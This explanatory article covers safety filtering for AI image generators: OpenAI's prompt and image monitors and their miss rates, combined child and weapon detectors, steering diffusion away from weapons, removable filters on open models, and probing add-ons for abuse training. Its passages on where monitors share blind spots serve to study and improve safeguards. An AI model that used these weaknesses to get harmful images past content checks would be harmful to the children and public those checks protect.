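3. After generation, the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The monitor takes in both text and images and reasons about the user's intent, so it could in principle apply a rule such as "no realistic firearms in the hands of children". OpenAI doesn't say whether its policy includes such a rule.

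The most detailed error rates come from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and let the model generate images from them. An automatic grader judged each result ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI measured how many of the forbidden images each safety layer would have caught. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, where the model plans the picture first and tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

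| Measure | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended safely. Thinking mode generated far fewer forbidden images but missed a larger share of them. Its approach suits combinations because a request for a child with a gun often has an acceptable version without the gun.

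In a newer test, the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts. The rates were 0.64% and 1.93% for violence and gore, and highest for prompts about wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27%. ChatGPT Images 2.0 had an overall rate of 1.64% on this test but 0.9% on an earlier one, so OpenAI's figures from different tests aren't comparable. None of the differences in unsafe image rates between the old and new models was statistically significant.

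ChatGPT Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can also make short animations. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), unsafe images got past the safeguards for 1.72% and 2.14% of 3,077 difficult prompts, again with no significant change overall. Animations add combinations that a check on single frames can miss, because the harm may be in the movement or the order of the frames. OpenAI applies some stricter rules to animations but acknowledges that such violations are still hard to detect.

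These tests count violations of OpenAI's own policy, which may permit some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as a child in an arcade. The much higher rate of harmful results they found for GPT-image-2 therefore doesn't separate harmful pairs that the filters missed from those that OpenAI chose to allow.

The system cards for 2.0 and 2.5 also don't state how often the filters block harmless requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's services produce about four billion images a week. At that volume, if the filters wrongly blocked one image in 1,000, they would block about four million harmless images a week.

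### Special checks for abuse material

Providers check for sexual imagery of children separately. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes two checks. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it can't recognise a newly generated picture. A classifier from Thorn looks for uncatalogued abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends similar tools to outside developers, including Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how urgently a person should review them.

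This kind of classifier is applied directly to a combination, but its accuracy is hard to establish. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five such classifiers are on the market and that their makers have little incentive to publish thorough evaluations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for a CSAM image classifier.

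CivitAI, a site that hosts other people's models, also changes the model behind its own online image generator. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation without Generation* that the generator uses a form of concept erasure to prevent abuse material, but that CivitAI depends on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful uploaded models.

### Two detectors and a rule

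A provider without a whole-scene judge could run a child detector and a weapon detector and block an image only when both respond. The best image-based detector that Creţu and colleagues tested on CC3M found 87.9% of child images and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. Assume a weapon detector that finds 95% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of images without one. If the two make their errors independently, the rule catches

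0.879 × 0.95 = 83.5%

of the pictures that show a child with a gun. It also blocks some pictures it should allow. For a gun without a child, the child detector has to make a mistake and the weapon detector has to be right, which happens in 0.109 × 0.95 = 10.4% of cases. For a child without a gun, the figure is 0.879 × 0.05 = 4.4%.

These rates are worse than they look because the combination is rare. Suppose a service generates a million pictures of people, of which 100 show a child with a gun, 2,000 a gun without a child, and 150,000 a child without a gun.

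| Picture shows | Number | Share blocked | Number blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and gun | 100 | 83.5% | 84 |
| Gun only | 2,000 | 10.4% | 207 |
| Child only | 150,000 | 4.4% | 6,593 |
| Neither | 847,900 | 0.5% | 4,621 |

The rule blocks about 11,500 pictures, and fewer than 1% of them show a child with a gun. Most of the wrongly blocked pictures show birthday parties and classrooms where the weapon detector falsely detected a weapon. A better weapon detector would therefore help more than a better child detector. If the weapon detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of pictures instead of 5%, the number of wrongly blocked pictures would fall from about 11,400 to about 1,300.

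Blocking a picture when either detector responds would catch 99.4% of the pictures of children with guns, but it would also block 88% of the pictures of children without guns.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

The errors of real detectors are rarely independent. For example, a dark or heavily stylised picture can make both a person's age and the object in their hands hard to recognise. How these shared errors affect the filter depends on how the provider combines the detectors.

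If a rule blocks a picture only when both detectors respond, a miss by either one lets the picture through, so misses do the least harm when they fall on the same pictures. In the example, the rule could catch from 82.9% of the pictures with both a child and a gun, if the detectors never miss the same picture, to 87.9%, if the child detector misses every picture that the weapon detector misses. Shared false alarms are a bigger problem. If the child detector responded every time the weapon detector wrongly did, the rule would block 5% of the pictures with neither a child nor a gun instead of 0.5%. That would be about 42,000 pictures in a million.

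Average detection rates can also hide a type of picture that the rule often misses. Suppose half the pictures of children with guns are photographs, where the detectors find 97.9% of the children and 99% of the guns, and half are drawings, where they find 77.9% and 91%. The averages are still 87.9% and 95%, and the rule still catches about 84% of the pictures overall. But it catches 97% of the photographs and only 71% of the drawings.

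In OpenAI's system, by contrast, either the prompt check or the image check can block a picture, so the system is weaker when both miss the same images. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the 685 forbidden images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, about 20 images (2.9%) would have got past both checks, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. The two checks were therefore close to independent on this test, and chance could explain much of the excess in standard mode.

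That is encouraging for harms that OpenAI's policy names, but both checks apply the same policy, so both would probably miss a combination that nobody thought to forbid.

### Toy guns, news photographs and history lessons

Even with perfect detectors, people would still have to decide which pictures containing both a child and something that resembles a gun should be blocked. A boy with a bright plastic water pistol is playing, but a realistic replica may look exactly like a real weapon. A newspaper may want to retouch a photograph of a child soldier for an article about the war he was forced to fight in. A history teacher may need a picture of a drummer boy among soldiers with muskets.

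A model that judges the whole scene can use details that the detectors ignore, such as who is holding the gun, whether it points at anyone, whether it looks real, and what surrounds it. It also doesn't need a list of every harmful pair, which would be impossible to complete. But someone has to write a policy for how these details matter. Some relevant facts aren't in the picture, such as whether the user is a teacher, as they may claim, and the provider usually can't check.

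Evidence about how well models make such judgements is mixed. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave a model that reads images and text a written guide for sorting pictures into safe, partly harmful, fully harmful and irrelevant. The model agreed with human judges on 90% of the pictures in the violence category, but only 79% for hate and 70% for harassment. These figures are rough because each category had only about 40 pictures, but the order makes sense because blood is easier to recognise in a picture than mockery.

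Zhang and colleagues' classifier was less accurate on HarmfulCmb, which suggests that new combinations may be even harder for filters to catch. A general model with a written policy might do better because it doesn't need labelled examples of each pair, but the OpenAI system cards don't report tests of this.

How strict a filter is should depend on how much harm its mistakes could do. For sexual imagery of children, a provider can reasonably block anything doubtful. For images of a child with a gun, it has milder options, such as sending doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate model or offering the same scene without the weapon.

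### Steering away from weapons during generation

A provider can also intervene while the model is generating the image. Safe Latent Diffusion does this with one broad description of unwanted content, but the method Kil and colleagues introduced in November 2026 divides each broad concept into families. For violence, the families are blood and gore, weapon threats, physical combat, and dramatic distress. Each family has words and example images for what to remove, and safe words to replace it with, such as a handshake or a calm conversation in place of a weapon threat.

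At each step, the software first decides whether to act. It compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture with the direction in which the harmful concept h would push it:

cos[ε(x, c) − ε(x), ε(x, h) − ε(x)] > τ

As before, x is the noisy image, c is the prompt and ε is the predicted noise. For violence, h is an average of descriptions such as "bloody scene", "weapon" and "fight". Once the similarity passes the threshold τ, the correction stays on for the rest of the generation.

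The software then decides where to act. It uses attention maps to measure how strongly each part of the picture matches each family and assigns every location to the family that matches best. This gives each family f a mask, M_f, with high values where the picture shows that family's content. Finally, it changes the prediction:

new prediction = usual prediction + s · Σ M_f · [ε(x, safe_f) − ε(x, harm_f)]

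The number s sets the strength. Each region moves away from its own family's harmful description and towards that family's safe one, so the method can treat a knife and a pool of blood differently in the same picture.

Kil and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the 60 most harmful I2P prompts in each of seven categories. They counted a picture as safe if it was fully or partly safe. For violence, the safe share rose from 36.7% to 88.3%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier method in their main comparison. Averaged over all seven categories, it rose from 35.0% to 73.6%, while the best earlier average was 57.6%. Merging the families of each concept into one description lowered the average to 67.6%, so dividing concepts into families accounts for some of the gain. The method was weakest on illegal activity, where only 46.7% of pictures were safe. It also takes about 5.3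 times as long per picture as ordinary generation with the same number of steps.

As published, the method removes weapon threats regardless of who holds the weapon, so it would push a soldier's rifle towards a handshake as readily as a child's. A prompt for a calm scene may not resemble "violence" closely enough to trigger the correction. The method also assigns each location to a single family, which makes combinations harder to handle because they depend on two regions, here the child and the gun.

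A developer could write a new family for "child with a gun", but its direction would overlap with the directions for ordinary children and ordinary guns. It would be more precise to run separate comparisons for "child" and "gun" and act only when both pass. Suppose the two directions have equal length and are at right angles, and the direction for the combined prompt lies along their sum. It then has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. A prompt for a gun alone has a cosine of 1 with "gun" and 0 with "child". With a threshold of 0.5, both comparisons would pass only for the combination, and the software could then correct only the region with the gun.

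The main tests by Kil and colleagues cover broad categories, so this version has not been tested. The overlap between concepts inside these models suggests that real directions are not at right angles, so the threshold might have to be much stricter. The two comparisons also don't show whether the child or the soldier beside him has the gun.

### Who runs the filter

A provider can enforce these safeguards, including guidance during generation, only when it runs the model itself. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider the ease of removing filters the main challenge in making open-weight models safe.

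Developers may also leave a filter out without meaning harm. According to *SDXL Safety Checker*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the standard software for running SDXL does not include the checker that came with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Companies that build services on open models can add their own filters, which work as well as any other provider's as long as users can use the model only through the service.

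People often share small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that adapt a large model to a particular subject or style. Hosting sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face can also remove harmful add-ons, but they first have to find them, and CivitAI alone reports hundreds of thousands of newly trained add-ons in a single month. If the suspected subject is child sexual abuse, the site can't test an add-on by generating pictures, because even the attempt is illegal in the United States and elsewhere.

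### Testing add-ons without producing images

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers at Thorn, developed a test that produces no pictures. Their method, Gaussian probing, examines how an add-on changes the activity inside the model:

1. Attach the add-on to its base model and feed in random noise, without a prompt.
2. Run the denoising steps and record the activity of chosen layers at each step, but never turn the result into an image.
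3. Average the recordings over the steps, repeat with other samples of noise, and average again. This gives one list of numbers for the add-on.
4. Give the list to a simple classifier that has learned from add-ons of known types.

With H for the recorded activity, Δ for the add-on, ν for a sample of noise, T for the number of steps and m for the number of samples, the list is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

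The researchers first tested what the classifier was detecting by training 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using several datasets and varied training settings. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the classifier separated the two kinds well but could barely distinguish add-ons trained on different datasets of the same kind. This suggests it was responding to the subject matter rather than to quirks of a dataset. It was also more robust to changes in superficial properties of the files than a classifier that reads the add-on's parameters directly.

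For the main test, authorised organisations kept control of add-ons specialised for CSAM, and the researchers never handled or generated any abuse images. The researchers compared these add-ons with about 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from CivitAI. The table's last column gives the lowest true detection rate reasonably consistent with finding every CSAM add-on in the sample (a one-sided 95% limit, calculated from the sample size).

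| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | Found | Lowest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 100% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 96% |

These limits may not hold if future add-ons differ from the ones tested, and people trying to avoid detection would have reason to make them different. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the types can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

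The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing limits restricted the researchers to four noise samples instead of 512. It also flagged 1.90% of the adult add-ons for FLUX.1-dev, but some of those may have been trained on abuse material. At a rate of 4.21%, a site that received 100,000 ordinary add-ons a month would get about 4,200 false alarms, so the test is better suited to selecting files for people to examine than to deleting them automatically.

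The method detects add-ons trained directly on the forbidden material, but it doesn't measure which concepts the base model can already combine or what several add-ons can do together. An add-on that improves drawings of rifles looks harmless, and so does one that improves drawings of children. Used together on a model that combines concepts well, they could produce the picture a provider wants to prevent, and testing each file separately would give no reason to flag either. A hosting site could at least lawfully generate test pictures of children with guns, but it would have to decide which of the many possible pairs of add-ons to try.
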